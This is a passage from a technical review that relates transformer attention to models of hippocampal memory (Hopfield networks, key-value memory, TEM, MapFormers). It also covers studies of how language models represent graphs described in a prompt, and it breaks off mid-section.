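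A network of n neurons has about n² pairwise connections, each able to store a few bits. Describing one memory takes about n bits, so these connections should hold about n memories, whatever the recall rule. Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, show that networks with higher capacity rely on additional connections. Written in terms of the original neurons alone, these networks need synapses that join three or more neurons at once, which is hard to arrange in a brain. Krotov and Hopfield replace these with ordinary synapses by adding a second layer of neurons.

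Their network has feature neurons, which represent the pattern, and memory neurons, which connect only to feature neurons. If ξ_μi is the strength of the connection between memory neuron μ and feature neuron i, the version that leads to attention is

τ_f dvᵢ/dt = Σ_μ ξ_μi softmax(h)_μ − vᵢ

τ_h dh_μ/dt = Σᵢ ξ_μi vᵢ − h_μ

where v and h are the input currents of the two groups and τ_f and τ_h set how fast they respond. When the memory neurons are much faster, each h_μ settles at the dot product between the current pattern and memory μ. The softmax makes the memory neurons compete, and the winners drive the feature neurons towards their patterns. One full step is the same as the update by Ramsauer and colleagues, with β = 1.

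For the three patterns above, the network would have eight feature neurons and three memory neurons. The memory neuron for A would have connections of 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 and −1, and the cue would give it an input of 6. This neuron is much like the index in Teyler and DiScenna's theory, because its activity does not describe A and only its connections lead back to the pattern.

This design limits the network to as many memories as it has memory neurons. Krotov and Hopfield suggest that some CA3 cells could be feature neurons and the others memory neurons, or that CA1 cells could be memory neurons for features in the entorhinal cortex. A rat's CA3 has about 300,000 of the relevant cells, so it could hold at most that many memories even if all of them were memory neurons. The model also makes each memory depend on a single cell, whereas engrams involve groups of cells. Krotov and Hopfield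 acknowledge that it is also unrealistic to require the connection from one neuron to another to be exactly as strong as the connection back. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) proposes a more compact memory store for machine learning, based on a continuous form of attention.

### Keys in the hippocampus, values in the cortex

In a Hopfield network, the same pattern has to serve for finding a memory and for storing its content. These jobs conflict, because two visits to the same café should have similar contents but need distinct addresses. A key-value memory separates them. In the simplest version, which Gershman and colleagues trace to work by Kohonen in 1972, each new pair of a key k and a value v changes a matrix of connections by

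ΔM = kᵀv

with both vectors written as rows. This is Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. A query q then retrieves

qM = Σ (q·kₙ)vₙ

Applying a softmax to the matches q·kₙ turns this into attention.

Gershman and colleagues propose that the brain keeps its keys in the hippocampus and its values in the neocortex. Part of their case is that forgetting is mostly a failure to find memories that are still stored. In experiments by Shiffrin, people studied a series of word lists and then had to recall the list before the latest one. Their performance depended on the length of the list they were recalling, not the length of the latest list, so the new words had not pushed out the old ones. Berens and colleagues had people learn where words appeared. Over time people recalled fewer locations, but they recalled those as accurately as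 before. These results fit a key-value memory, but they also fit any memory in which similar items compete at recall, including one without separate keys.

People's knowledge of their own memory provides more specific evidence for separate keys. People who can't answer a trivia question can often predict whether they will recognise the answer, and they can say whether they know an answer faster than they can give it. If keys are stored separately from values, a query can match a key without retrieving the value. Most memory models lack this step because they compute familiarity by comparing the cue with the stored content itself. But studies of these abilities typically test general knowledge, which neuroscientists usually attribute to the neocortex, so they don't show that the keys are in the hippocampus.

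Chanales and colleagues recorded hippocampal activity while people learned routes that shared a stretch of road. As they learned, the activity patterns for the shared stretch became less alike across routes, until they were less similar than the patterns for parts of the routes that did not overlap. People whose patterns separated more told the routes apart more accurately. Good keys should separate the journeys in this way, whereas an accurate map should represent the same road the same way on each route. Gershman and colleagues call their links between brains and transformers speculative, and note that nobody has tested their prediction that this separation should be reversible.

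### A fixed scaffold of grid cells

Vector-HaSH, a model of the hippocampus that Chandra, Sharma and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, uses fixed random keys, whereas a transformer learns how to make its keys. As Gershman and colleagues describe it, the model has a sensory layer that represents the cortex, a large hippocampal layer and several modules of grid cells. Each module can settle only into certain stable states.

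A partial or noisy sensory input activates the hippocampal layer, which drives the grid modules. The modules settle into the nearest stable state, which removes the noise. Fixed random connections then turn that state into a clean hippocampal pattern, which reconstructs the full sensory memory. Learning changes only the connections between the hippocampal and sensory layers, through a Hebbian rule. The grid cells and their connections with the hippocampus form a scaffold that exists before any memory is stored.

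Combining modules gives the model many addresses. Three modules with 9, 16 and 25 states have only 50 states in total but 9 × 16 × 25 = 3,600 combinations. The addresses are also well separated, so recall worsens gradually as memories accumulate, whereas in many other memory models, including Hopfield's, it collapses once the number of memories passes a limit. Gershman and colleagues report that the scaffold even outperforms a network trained to reconstruct its inputs. Their assessment is not independent, because one of them, Fiete, helped to develop Vector-HaSH.

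Vector-HaSH shows one way the hippocampus could be both an index and a map. Its hippocampal patterns contain no sensory content, but they can correspond to positions because they depend on grid cells. Its fixed scaffold is also consistent with the finding that grid cells keep their relations to one another across environments and during sleep. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a rival model closely linked to transformers, instead learns addresses that suit the structure of the environment. Neither model predicts that an ordinary language model will have grid-like keys, because the equivalence between attention and Hopfield networks holds whatever the keys represent.

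### Attention heads and free recall

Trained language models offer a more direct test of whether attention behaves like human memory. In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to move on to another that was near it in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, explains this with a context vector t that changes gradually as the words go by:

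tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + bcᵢ

Here cᵢ is the context that word i adds, b sets how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps the length of t at one. If every word adds an entirely new context, b = 0.7 makes ρ about 0.71. The similarity between contexts is then 0.71 for neighbouring words, 0.51 for words two places apart and 0.19 for those five places apart. Recalling a word brings back its context, which partly matches the contexts of its neighbours. Words that came after the recalled word have an advantage because their contexts include a trace of it.

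*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares CMR with induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. After "ant bell cup door ant bell", an induction head matches the second "bell" to the first and raises the probability of "cup". Ji-An and colleagues show that CMR can be written as two attention steps of this kind. The first step uses the current word as a query to retrieve the context in which it appeared before, and the second uses that context as a query to retrieve the words whose contexts match it best.

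They then fitted CMR to the attention scores of heads in 12 models, including GPT-2 and Llama3-8B. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the mean squared error averaged 0.11, compared with 1.0 for bell-shaped curves with the same number of parameters. The fitted values of b fell in a similar range to people's. Removing the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best made most models worse at using earlier text to predict later text than removing random heads did. Ji-An and colleagues caution that these heads might matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human memory. CMR also updates its context one word at a time, whereas the position codes in a transformer don't depend on what came before.

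The resemblance to human recall is weaker in the models' predictions. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models 500 words in random order followed by a repeat of the middle word, and averaged the predictions over 5,000 shuffles. In people, the chance of recalling a word falls off gradually on both sides of the last one recalled. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma instead favoured the word immediately after the repeated one's first appearance, with little preference for other neighbours. Llama showed nearly equal preference for words at all positions in the list, even though CMR fits some of its heads. Removing 100 induction heads greatly reduced the preference for the next word in the models that had it, while removing random heads often increased it.

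CMR produces a strict preference for the next word when b = 1 and the context keeps no trace of earlier words. The models' output therefore resembles reciting a list in order more than free recall. The softmax may explain part of the mismatch, because Ji-An and colleagues fitted the scores before this step. If the next word scores 4 points higher than the one after it, the softmax gives it about 55 times as much weight, which can turn a graded curve into a single peak.

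*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a closer parallel for judgements about the order of events. In each of two Llama-3 models, a single attention head stores a code for time as the model reads and retrieves it when the model judges order. Removing or amplifying that code at retrieval substantially changed the models' accuracy. This links the retrieved code itself to the models' order judgements, a link that removing whole heads could not establish. The main evidence comes from one task.

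### Copying, forgetting and sleep

According to indexing theory, the content of a memory is stored outside the hippocampus, and recall reactivates the cortical neurons that were active during the original experience. An attention head stores each value alongside its key and adds what it retrieves to the activation at the current token. Attention therefore fits the key-value account of retrieval better than it fits indexing theory.

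A transformer also keeps a key and a value for every token in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, whereas people lose track of words on a list of 20. One reply to this contrast is that a stored item can still be hard to retrieve, in a transformer or in a brain. Suppose the right key scores 4 points higher than every other key. With one other key, it gets 98% of the attention, but with a thousand, it gets only 5%. Interference at retrieval can therefore make a transformer fail on text that it still holds in full. Gershman and colleagues explain most human forgetting the same way.

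Transformers write to this memory by adding a new entry, whereas brains change synapses. For attention without the softmax, this difference disappears, because adding kᵀv to a matrix gives exactly the same output as keeping a list of keys and values. With the softmax, a fixed matrix can only approximate the list. But synapses can also make copies. Gershman and colleagues describe a rule by Tyulmankov and colleagues that changes the synapse from input neuron j to memory slot i by an amount proportional to

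μγᵢ(xⱼ − K_ij)

Here μ is a chemical signal that switches learning on, and γᵢ is 1 only for the slot that has gone unused the longest. After one full-sized step, the synapses onto that slot are a copy of the input x. The rule resembles a form of rapid learning observed in the hippocampus. Reusing a slot erases the memory it held, which doesn't happen in a context window.

Consolidation is harder to match in a transformer. According to indexing theory, reactivating the index during sleep strengthens the connections between cortical neurons, so the fast memory gradually trains the slow one. A transformer's weights are also a slow memory. Irie and colleagues proved that a linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory whose keys are the layer's training inputs and whose values are the resulting error signals. Gershman and colleagues used this equivalence to restore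 a small network's lost ability to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its accuracy had fallen from about 99% to 9% after it learned to classify clothes, and amplifying the stored traces of the digits restored it without retraining. But an ordinary transformer's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so what it stores during reading never passes into the slow memory.

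## The transformer that learns grid cells and place cells

Attention can use any kind of information as a key, and position would be a useful key for an animal finding its way around. In *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) built a transformer whose keys are positions that it updates from its own movements. After training, some of its position units resembled grid cells and its memory units resembled place cells. They explained this resemblance by showing that, apart from a softmax and under a few assumptions, the transformer's attention step is the same calculation as recall in the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an existing model of the hippocampal formation.

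### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) introduces a model, TEM, designed for a prediction task. A simulated animal wanders over a grid on which every place holds a randomly chosen object, and the model has to predict the next object after each step. The task is repeated on many grids, each with a different arrangement of objects. Learning one arrangement doesn't help with the next, but the way movements combine stays the same. For example, a step south, then east, then north, then west always leads back to the start. On a hexagonal grid with 19 places and 42 links, a model that has learned such rules can work out every link after 18 steps, just enough to visit each place once.

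TEM keeps separate codes for where the animal is and what it senses. The location code g is a vector that changes with each action a:

g_t+1 = σ(g_t W_a)

Here W_a is a matrix the model learns for that action, and σ is a nonlinear function. This is path integration, except that the model has to learn what each movement does. The sensory code x represents the current object. Whittington and colleagues identify g with the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, and x with the lateral entorhinal cortex, which carries information about objects.

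The model's hippocampus binds the two codes by multiplying every entry of x by every entry of g:

p = flatten(xᵀg)

This is an outer product, and flattening it turns the table of products into one long vector. Each unit in p is active only when both of its inputs are. TEM stores these vectors by Hebbian learning, in a matrix

M = Σ p_τᵀp_τ

where τ runs over past steps. To predict an object, TEM computes the location code for the next place and uses it as a cue, with a 1 in every sensory entry because the object is unknown. Multiplying the cue by M, usually several times, recovers a stored p, and adding up its entries over the location units leaves the object. The same memory also works in reverse. Seeing a familiar object retrieves the location where the animal last saw it, which TEM uses to correct errors that have built up in its path integration.

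Training changes the action matrices slowly, over many environments, while M records what is where in the current one. The location code g must differ between places, so that each can have its own memory, but it must be the same for a given place whichever route the animal takes there. These requirements also apply outside space. In a family tree, "uncle" must change g in the same way as "father" followed by "brother", but not in the same way as "brother" followed by "father". After training on many family trees, TEM could correctly infer that Fran is Bob's niece when given that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother.

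On spatial grids, TEM's location units developed grid-like and band-like firing patterns and kept their relations to one another in new environments. Its hippocampal units fired in particular places and remapped. When the simulated animal spent more time near walls, some location units came to resemble border cells, and when it approached objects, some came to resemble cells that fire at a fixed distance and direction from any object.

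Whittington and colleagues also used TEM to predict how real place cells remap when the environment changes. In TEM, a hippocampal unit keeps its location input across environments, so a place cell that fires where a certain grid cell fires should move to another spot where the same grid cell fires. Because each grid cell fires at many spots, the move would look random to anyone recording only place cells, and neuroscientists commonly believed that remapping was random.

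They tested this on existing recordings from seven rats in two environments and four mice in a real and a virtual room. For each pair of a place cell and a grid cell, they measured how active the grid cell was at the place cell's peak, then correlated these values between the two environments. The correlation was 0.32 over 115 pairs in the rats and 0.27 over 64 pairs in the mice, both higher than for randomly shifted place fields. For TEM's own units it was 0.31. The effect is modest, perhaps because a place cell gets input from several grid modules. But it is better evidence for the model than grid-like units are, because the model predicted this relation.

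### From recall to attention

The link to transformers comes from writing out one step of recall. For a cue q, it gives the same kind of weighted sum as a Hopfield network:

qM = Σ (q·p_τ)p_τ

The entries of p_τ are products of location and sensory entries, and the cue contains only the current location g_t, repeated for every sensory unit. The match therefore splits into two factors:

q·p_τ = (g_t·g_τ)X_τ

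where X_τ is the sum of the entries of x_τ. Adding up the retrieved memory over the location units turns each p_τ into G_τx_τ, where G_τ is the sum of the entries of g_τ. What TEM recalls is then

x_recalled = Σ (g_t·g_τ)X_τG_τx_τ

If X_τG_τ has the same value α for every memory, this becomes

x_recalled = α Σ (g_t·g_τ)x_τ

In attention, the sum would be

Σ softmax(g_t·g_τ/√d)x_τ

where d is the length of a key. The current location is the query, past locations are the keys, and past observations are the values.

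This derivation makes several changes to TEM. It uses one step of recall, where TEM can use several, and leaves out the function that sets negative values to zero after each step in TEM. It also assumes that X_τG_τ is constant. If a single 1 among zeros represents each object, X_τ is always 1, but nothing in the equations keeps G_τ constant. Whittington and colleagues argue that training probably does, because otherwise some memories would be recalled too easily whatever the cue. The softmax doesn't follow from TEM either, and they added it to get a standard attention step.

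The resulting network, the TEM-transformer, differs from an ordinary transformer in how it computes keys, queries and values. It uses one matrix to compute both keys and queries from positions alone, and it computes values only from observations. The positions come from the same recurrent rule as TEM's location code, so they depend on the actions taken rather than on the number of tokens seen. The network can look up only its past experiences, as a language model can look back only at earlier text.

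### Predicting the cat

In the 2021 paper's example, the network sees a cat, moves north and sees a dog, moves east and sees a frog, moves south and sees a pig, then moves west. It has to predict the cat, although it has never gone west from the pig.

A simple position code shows how this can work. Each place has two pairs of numbers, the first for east-west position and the second for north-south. Both pairs start at (1, 0). A step east turns the first pair by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), and a step west turns it back. Steps north and south do the same to the second pair. The cat is at (1, 0, 1, 0) and the pig at (0, 1, 1, 0), so moving west from the pig gives the query (1, 0, 1, 0). The table compares this query with the four keys. The last two columns give the attention weights when each match is multiplied by 1/√4 = 0.5, the standard scaling, and when it is multiplied by 4.

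| Object | Key | Match with query | Weight, scaling 0.5 | Weight, scaling 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.387 | 0.964 |
| Dog | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.235 | 0.018 |
| Frog | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Pig | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.235 | 0.018 |

Each object has its own entry in the recalled vector, so these weights are also the vector's entries, and the cat's is the largest in both columns. It is also the largest without the softmax, because TEM's simplified recall weights the objects in proportion to 2, 1, 0 and 1. The entries of every key add up to 2, so this code meets the assumption of constant weighting.

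The prediction succeeds because the four movements cancel in the position code, so the fifth step matches the first. If the keys were step numbers, as in a standard transformer, these two steps would have no special match. If the query were the pig itself, the network would have nothing to retrieve, because nothing has followed the pig yet. In this small code, however, four steps east lead back to the same numbers. Additional pairs that turn by smaller angles would distinguish distant places, much as grid modules with different spacings do.

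The TEM-transformer has to learn its own action matrices because it isn't given a code like this. It also increases the scaling with the logarithm of the number of stored memories, because otherwise the weight on the right memory would shrink as others accumulated. It doesn't store the same object at the same place twice, because duplicates would favour places it visits often.

### Grid-like positions and place-like memories

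Whittington and colleagues trained the network on grids where each place has four neighbours. Some of its position units developed regular lattices of firing fields, and others fired in parallel bands, like some cells recorded in rats. They present as grid-like any active unit that scores above zero for hexagonal structure. The usual threshold is 0.3 to 0.5, so some of those units may not qualify as grid cells.

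One objection to earlier networks with grid cells was that they learned to predict place cells their designers had chosen. This network avoids that objection because it learns from objects and actions alone. Its designers still made important decisions. They gave it a position code that observations could not overwrite directly, a separate matrix for each action, and a penalty on high activity in the position units.

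To find place cells, they used Krotov and Hopfield's version of attention, which consists of feature neurons and memory neurons. Each memory neuron's activity is one of the softmax weights. In the example, the neuron for the cat's memory would be strongly active when the animal is at the starting point and nearly silent elsewhere, at least with the higher scaling. In simulations, these neurons had compact firing fields, and neurons with neighbouring fields in one environment did not tend to have neighbouring fields in the next.

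This remapping is random, which conflicts with the evidence for TEM. In the recordings, place fields tended to move to locations that fitted the grid. Whittington and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus also contains feature neurons, which get input from grid cells and keep their relation to those cells. Recordings would then include both these neurons and the ones that remap randomly, so the population as a whole would show a partial relation to the grid. This is possible, but it is an additional assumption. In the original TEM, the relation follows from the model because every hippocampal unit combines location and object.

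The TEM-transformer needs far fewer neurons than TEM when memories involve several brain areas. With 100 location units and 50 sensory units, TEM needs 5,000 hippocampal units to represent their outer product. Adding a third area with 20 units raises this to 100,000. The TEM-transformer needs only 20 more feature neurons, because one memory neuron can index a memory across all three areas.

The TEM-transformer also learned from fewer examples than TEM, judging by its accuracy on links it had never taken to places it had already visited, and each update took less time. Whittington and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, because they used TEM's published code without optimising its speed. They also stopped at 20,000 updates, although full training can take 50,000 according to the original paper. The difference was large, but these tests can't show how much of it comes from attention.

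### What carries over to language models

Unlike Llama-2, the TEM-transformer has to use the positions it encodes, because its keys contain only positions and it has no other way to select a past observation. The network also predicts objects across links it has never taken, so it passes the test for a map that supports new inferences.

Neither result transfers to an ordinary language model, because its keys and queries mix position with content and its position encodings follow the order of the tokens. Nothing in the standard design turns the word "north" into a change of position. A language model might learn to do that in its later layers, as the foraging model of Baumgartner and colleagues seems to, but the derivation doesn't show that it will or that the result would look like grid cells.

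The derivation connects the transformer to the brain only through TEM, a model of the hippocampus. Whittington and colleagues base the relationship on the mathematics, not on the similar-looking cells, and they present TEM as an account of what the hippocampal formation computes, without claiming that it is biologically realistic. They note that people with major hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, so if the brain does something like a transformer's computation for language, it probably does so outside the hippocampus. In 2021 they also speculated that the cortex might have its own short-term memory neurons and that, in language, grammar takes the place of spatial position.

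### Maps made of clones

A different model learns maps without any location code. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) starts from the problem that different places can look identical. Suppose an animal experiences the sequences A, C, E and B, C, D. If its model has a single state for C, the animal will also expect A, C, D. The solution is to give C two copies, or clones, so that one follows A and leads to E, and the other follows B and leads to D. The model begins with a fixed number of clones for each observation and learns the probability of moving from one clone to another after each action.

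In one test, a room had 48 locations but only four colours. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the learned connections between clones reproduced the room's layout, apart from a few redundant clones. The model was not given the meaning of its actions or the fact that the room was two-dimensional. In another test, it explored two overlapping rooms separately, taking 10,000 steps in each, and joined them into a single map. It also mapped a six-by-eight room with distinct observations only near the walls, but in a nine-by-eleven room it confused some locations in the middle.

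To plan a route, the clone-graph model fixes the current clone and the goal and infers the actions that connect them. TEM was built to predict observations and has no such planning step. But TEM separates the rules of space from the objects in a particular room, so once trained, it can predict correctly the first time it returns to a place by a new route. George and colleagues report that clone graphs can also transfer what they have learned to new environments.

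It is hard to tell from existing recordings whether the brain works more like TEM or a clone graph. When mice run laps of a track and get a reward every fourth lap, some of their hippocampal neurons fire at a certain spot on only one of the four laps. Both models reproduce this, TEM because its location code comes to cover the whole four-lap cycle, and clone graphs because they use different clones for the same spot on different laps. If the brain works more like a clone graph, we can learn less about it from the TEM-transformer's resemblance to TEM.

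### Position encodings that depend on the input

The TEM-transformer has two practical problems. It has to update its position one step at a time, which loses the main speed advantage of transformers, and its designers have to specify which inputs are actions. Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, address both by changing the rotary position encoding that many transformers use. Instead of turning queries and keys by the same amount for every token, a MapFormer learns how far each token should turn them. For one pair of numbers in the code, the angle after t tokens is

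θ_t = ω(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_t)

where Δ is the movement that the network assigns to each token, and ω sets how fast that pair turns. If every Δ is 1, this is the standard method. Rotations of a pair of numbers have the same combined effect in any order, so the network can add up all the angles in parallel. One of the two versions of MapFormer runs only about 4% slower than the standard model.

Rambaud and colleagues gave their networks walks as sequences of alternating actions and objects, without marking which was which. They measured accuracy only on returns to places already visited, because the objects at new places are unpredictable.

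| Network | Walks like those in training | Longer walks on larger grids |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rotation, one layer | 46% | 39% |
| Standard rotation, four layers | 82% | 68% |
| MapFormer, movement has one dimension | 66% | 62% |
| MapFormer, movement has two dimensions | 100% | 99% |

All the MapFormers in the table had one layer. After training, the two-dimensional network assigned almost no movement to objects and opposite movements to opposite directions, so it had learned on its own which tokens were actions. The comparison doesn't show that standard transformers can't learn such maps, because the baselines were small and the foraging model of Baumgartner and colleagues, a GPT-2 model, learned to navigate unfamiliar grids. Building in path integration seems to make the map easier to learn and more reliable on long walks. But it also makes the periodic position code part of the design,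 so a MapFormer can't help explain why the brain has one.

Family trees are harder because the order of the steps matters. The father of someone's mother is not the mother of their father, but adding the two angles gives the same position for both. Rambaud and colleagues therefore tried larger rotation matrices, whose combined effect depends on the order in which they are applied. The best of these networks was 100% accurate on trees like those in training and 91% accurate in a harder test, compared with 72% and 61% for the equivalent network with simple rotations. But these networks must again update their position one step at a time, as TEM does.

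They also tested the method on ordinary text, training two 12-layer language models on about 100 billion tokens. The MapFormer's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, was 18.79, compared with 19.14 for the standard model. On pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the two models scored 79% and 78%. If learned positions captured grammar, as Whittington, Warren and Behrens had proposed, the benefit should have appeared on this test. Rambaud and colleagues call these results preliminary, and both models were undertrained. Grammar may also depend on order as family trees do, and the version they tested on text can't represent that.

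### Positions and slots in the prefrontal cortex

Someone repeating a short list can keep it in mind as ongoing activity, without stored associations. Neuroscientists link this kind of memory to the prefrontal cortex. *A Tale of Two Algorithms* (Whittington, Dorrell, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) extends TEM to it. As Rambaud and colleagues describe it, the model has no separate location code. Its activity consists of structured slots, and each action moves the contents between slots, so an item's position is implicit in the slot it occupies. For example, if the slots hold a cat, a dog and a frog, a step forward could shift the dog into the slot that the model reads out next.

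Such a model could apply the same pattern to new items, as the prefrontal cortex also seems to do. *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* cites recordings of frontal neurons that track an animal's progress towards a goal, regardless of where the goal is or how far the animal has to go.

MapFormers come in two versions that correspond to these two kinds of memory. The first keeps position in separate units, like TEM, and the second rotates the content, like the prefrontal model. In tests of recall, the first version did better with long walks and large numbers of objects, but it ran about a third slower on models sized for text. Standard rotary encoding is a special case of the second version in which every token rotates the content by the same amount, whatever the token means.

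## Graphs and family trees described in a prompt

The TEM-transformer can navigate a new environment because its designers gave it a position code that changes with each movement. An ordinary language model has no such code, and its weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so any map it forms of something described in the prompt has to be in its activations. The foraging model of Baumgartner and colleagues formed such a map, but only after training on a million grids. Several studies have looked for the same ability in models trained mostly on ordinary text.

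### Random walks over familiar words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk over the grid produced a text such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane", in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. They gave long walks to Llama-3.1-8B without any explanation, and measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to the current word's neighbours.

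They also averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. As the walk got longer, the averages in the late layers took on the shape of the grid. Rings and hexagonal lattices gave similar results. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides. Their activations were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but far apart by layer 26.

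To see whether a prompt can override what the model learned in training, the researchers linked the seven weekdays in a shuffled order. The usual circle of weekdays still took up the two strongest components, and a ring in the shuffled order appeared in the third and fourth. Once the model had read enough of the prompt, its predictions still followed the new order.

Park and colleagues measured how well the activations fit a graph by their Dirichlet energy:

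E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose four words form a ring, and their activations are in the same order at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Each link has a squared length of 1, so the energy is 4, counting each link once. Swapping two neighbouring words turns two links into diagonals and raises the energy to 6.

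In Llama, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. They also considered a simpler possibility, that the model copies whatever followed the current word earlier in the text. Such a model can succeed as soon as the current word has appeared before. If each of n words is equally likely at every step, the chance that a given word has appeared among the first l is

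1 − (1 − 1/n)^l

With 25 words, this is 87% after 50 steps and 98% after 100. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, which doesn't match this curve or a similar one that requires two earlier appearances. But both curves assume that a model that copies goes straight from ignorance to certainty. If it became more confident with each repetition, its accuracy would improve more gradually, so the comparison doesn't rule out copying.

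### Is the grid a by-product of copying?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that a model can trace the graph by copying, without any map, because whatever followed a word earlier in a random walk is always one of its neighbours. Two kinds of attention head are enough for this copying. Previous-token heads add information about each word's predecessor to its activation, and induction heads use that information to repeat what followed the current word before.

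Removing the two strongest previous-token heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced its accuracy from about 90% to below 60%, and removing 32 of them reduced it to about 30%. Removing 32 induction heads reduced accuracy to about 40%, while removing 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The grid still appeared in the plotted activations without the induction heads, but not without the previous-token heads. A model can therefore have the grid in its activations and still do badly at the task.

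Arditi's explanation for the grid is that previous-token heads mix each word with its neighbours. If e_i is a random vector for word i, the simplest version of this is

ẽ_i = e_i + the average of e_j over the neighbours of i

A single round of this mixing turned 16 random vectors into a recognisable grid. A ring of ten words shows why. Mixing multiplies a wave that goes through n cycles around the ring by

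1 + cos(2πn/10)

This is 1.81 for the slowest wave and zero for the fastest. Random vectors contain all the waves in roughly equal amounts, so the slowest pair starts with about 22% of the variance. After mixing, it has about 60%, and plotting that pair gives a ring. Slow waves also have low Dirichlet energy, because they change little from one word to the next. Park and colleagues prove that the activations with the lowest energy have the slowest waves as their leading components, excluding the trivial case where every word has the same activation. A map that the model uses would therefore look the same in these plots as a by-product of copying.

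Arditi acknowledges that this account doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of a text. Arditi also notes that real heads transform the information they copy, whereas in this account they only add one vector to another.

Ransome (2026, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*) erased the three dimensions that contained most of the grid to test whether the model uses it. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while erasing three random dimensions had no effect. Also removing the two strongest copying heads reduced accuracy further, so the heads and the erased dimensions seem to contribute in partly different ways. The result suggests that the model uses some of the geometry, but the erased dimensions also help distinguish words, which copying needs too.

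### Two graphs at once

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B texts that switched between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When each graph supplied half of the text, the researchers could recover both from the model's activations, in sets of directions at right angles to each other. They argue that a model that only copied transitions would have produced a single blend of the two graphs.

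This argument is weaker than it looks, because principal components are always at right angles to one another. Mixing each word with its neighbours from both graphs would strengthen the slow waves of both, which could then appear in separate components. The researchers' measure of fit, for which lower is better, also didn't improve with context. It went from 0.785 in short texts to 0.828 in long ones.

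They also found that the model needed more text to follow the grid than the ring, which they interpret as a preference for simpler structures. But the grid has 48 one-way transitions and the ring has 32, so each transition comes up less often on the grid, and a copying mechanism would probably learn the grid more slowly too.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues used interventions to show that late activations control which graph the model follows. When they replaced the activation at the end of a ring text with one from a grid text that ended on the same word, the model switched almost completely to the word's neighbours on the grid, even those that had never followed it in the ring text. Those neighbours had almost certainly followed it in the grid text, though, so the new activation may simply have carried a prediction copied from that text. In another test, they added the average difference between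 grid and ring activations to new ring texts. This produced 45% of the full change in preference, while adding random directions had almost no effect. They conclude that copying and a representation of the whole graph work in parallel.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, give better evidence against the explanation that models only copy exact pairs of words. They built a four-by-four grid of hidden places and gave each place four words with related meanings, such as four animals or four foods. The text followed a walk through the grid, showing one of the current place's four words at random at each step. They kept certain pairs of words from appearing next to each other, even though their places were neighbours. Gemma 2 27B still favoured those pairs over pairs from places that weren't neighbours, though less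 strongly than pairs that were allowed to appear together.

The model must therefore have generalised from other pairs. It may not have needed a map, because the words at each place were similar in meaning. If foods have followed animals in the text, an attention head that matches words by meaning could predict a food after a new animal. A harder test would give each place four unrelated words, so that only their positions in the walk connected them.

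Hosseini and colleagues also found that longer contexts straighten the path that a walk traces through activation space. They measured straightness by the angle between successive steps. Straighter paths correlated with better predictions on grids, but not in tasks where the model had to learn a rule from a few examples. They didn't intervene on the paths, so they don't know whether straightening improves predictions.

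The evidence best supports the view that the model traces graphs mostly by copying and uses part of the resulting geometry. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which compares ways of building models, uses the same task and marks the point in the text where copying becomes possible. After that point, a high score alone doesn't show that a model has learned the graph.

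### Using the graph for something else

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B could use a map for more than continuing the walk that produced it. In one experiment, the model either continued a walk directly or read the walk in a user's message and gave the next word in its reply. The activations matched the graph about equally well in both cases. The models reliably chose a valid word when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when they had to reply.

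Copying could explain this difference. When a model continues the walk, the current word is the last token, so an induction head can find earlier appearances of that word. In a reply, several formatting tokens come between the walk and the prediction. A model with a usable map should still be able to identify where the walk ended.

A second experiment added examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and then asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. On four-by-four grids, accuracy was about 40%. The grid has eight such pairs, and the prompt used six as examples, which left four words. The question named one of these, so a model that chose at random among the other three would be right a third of the time.

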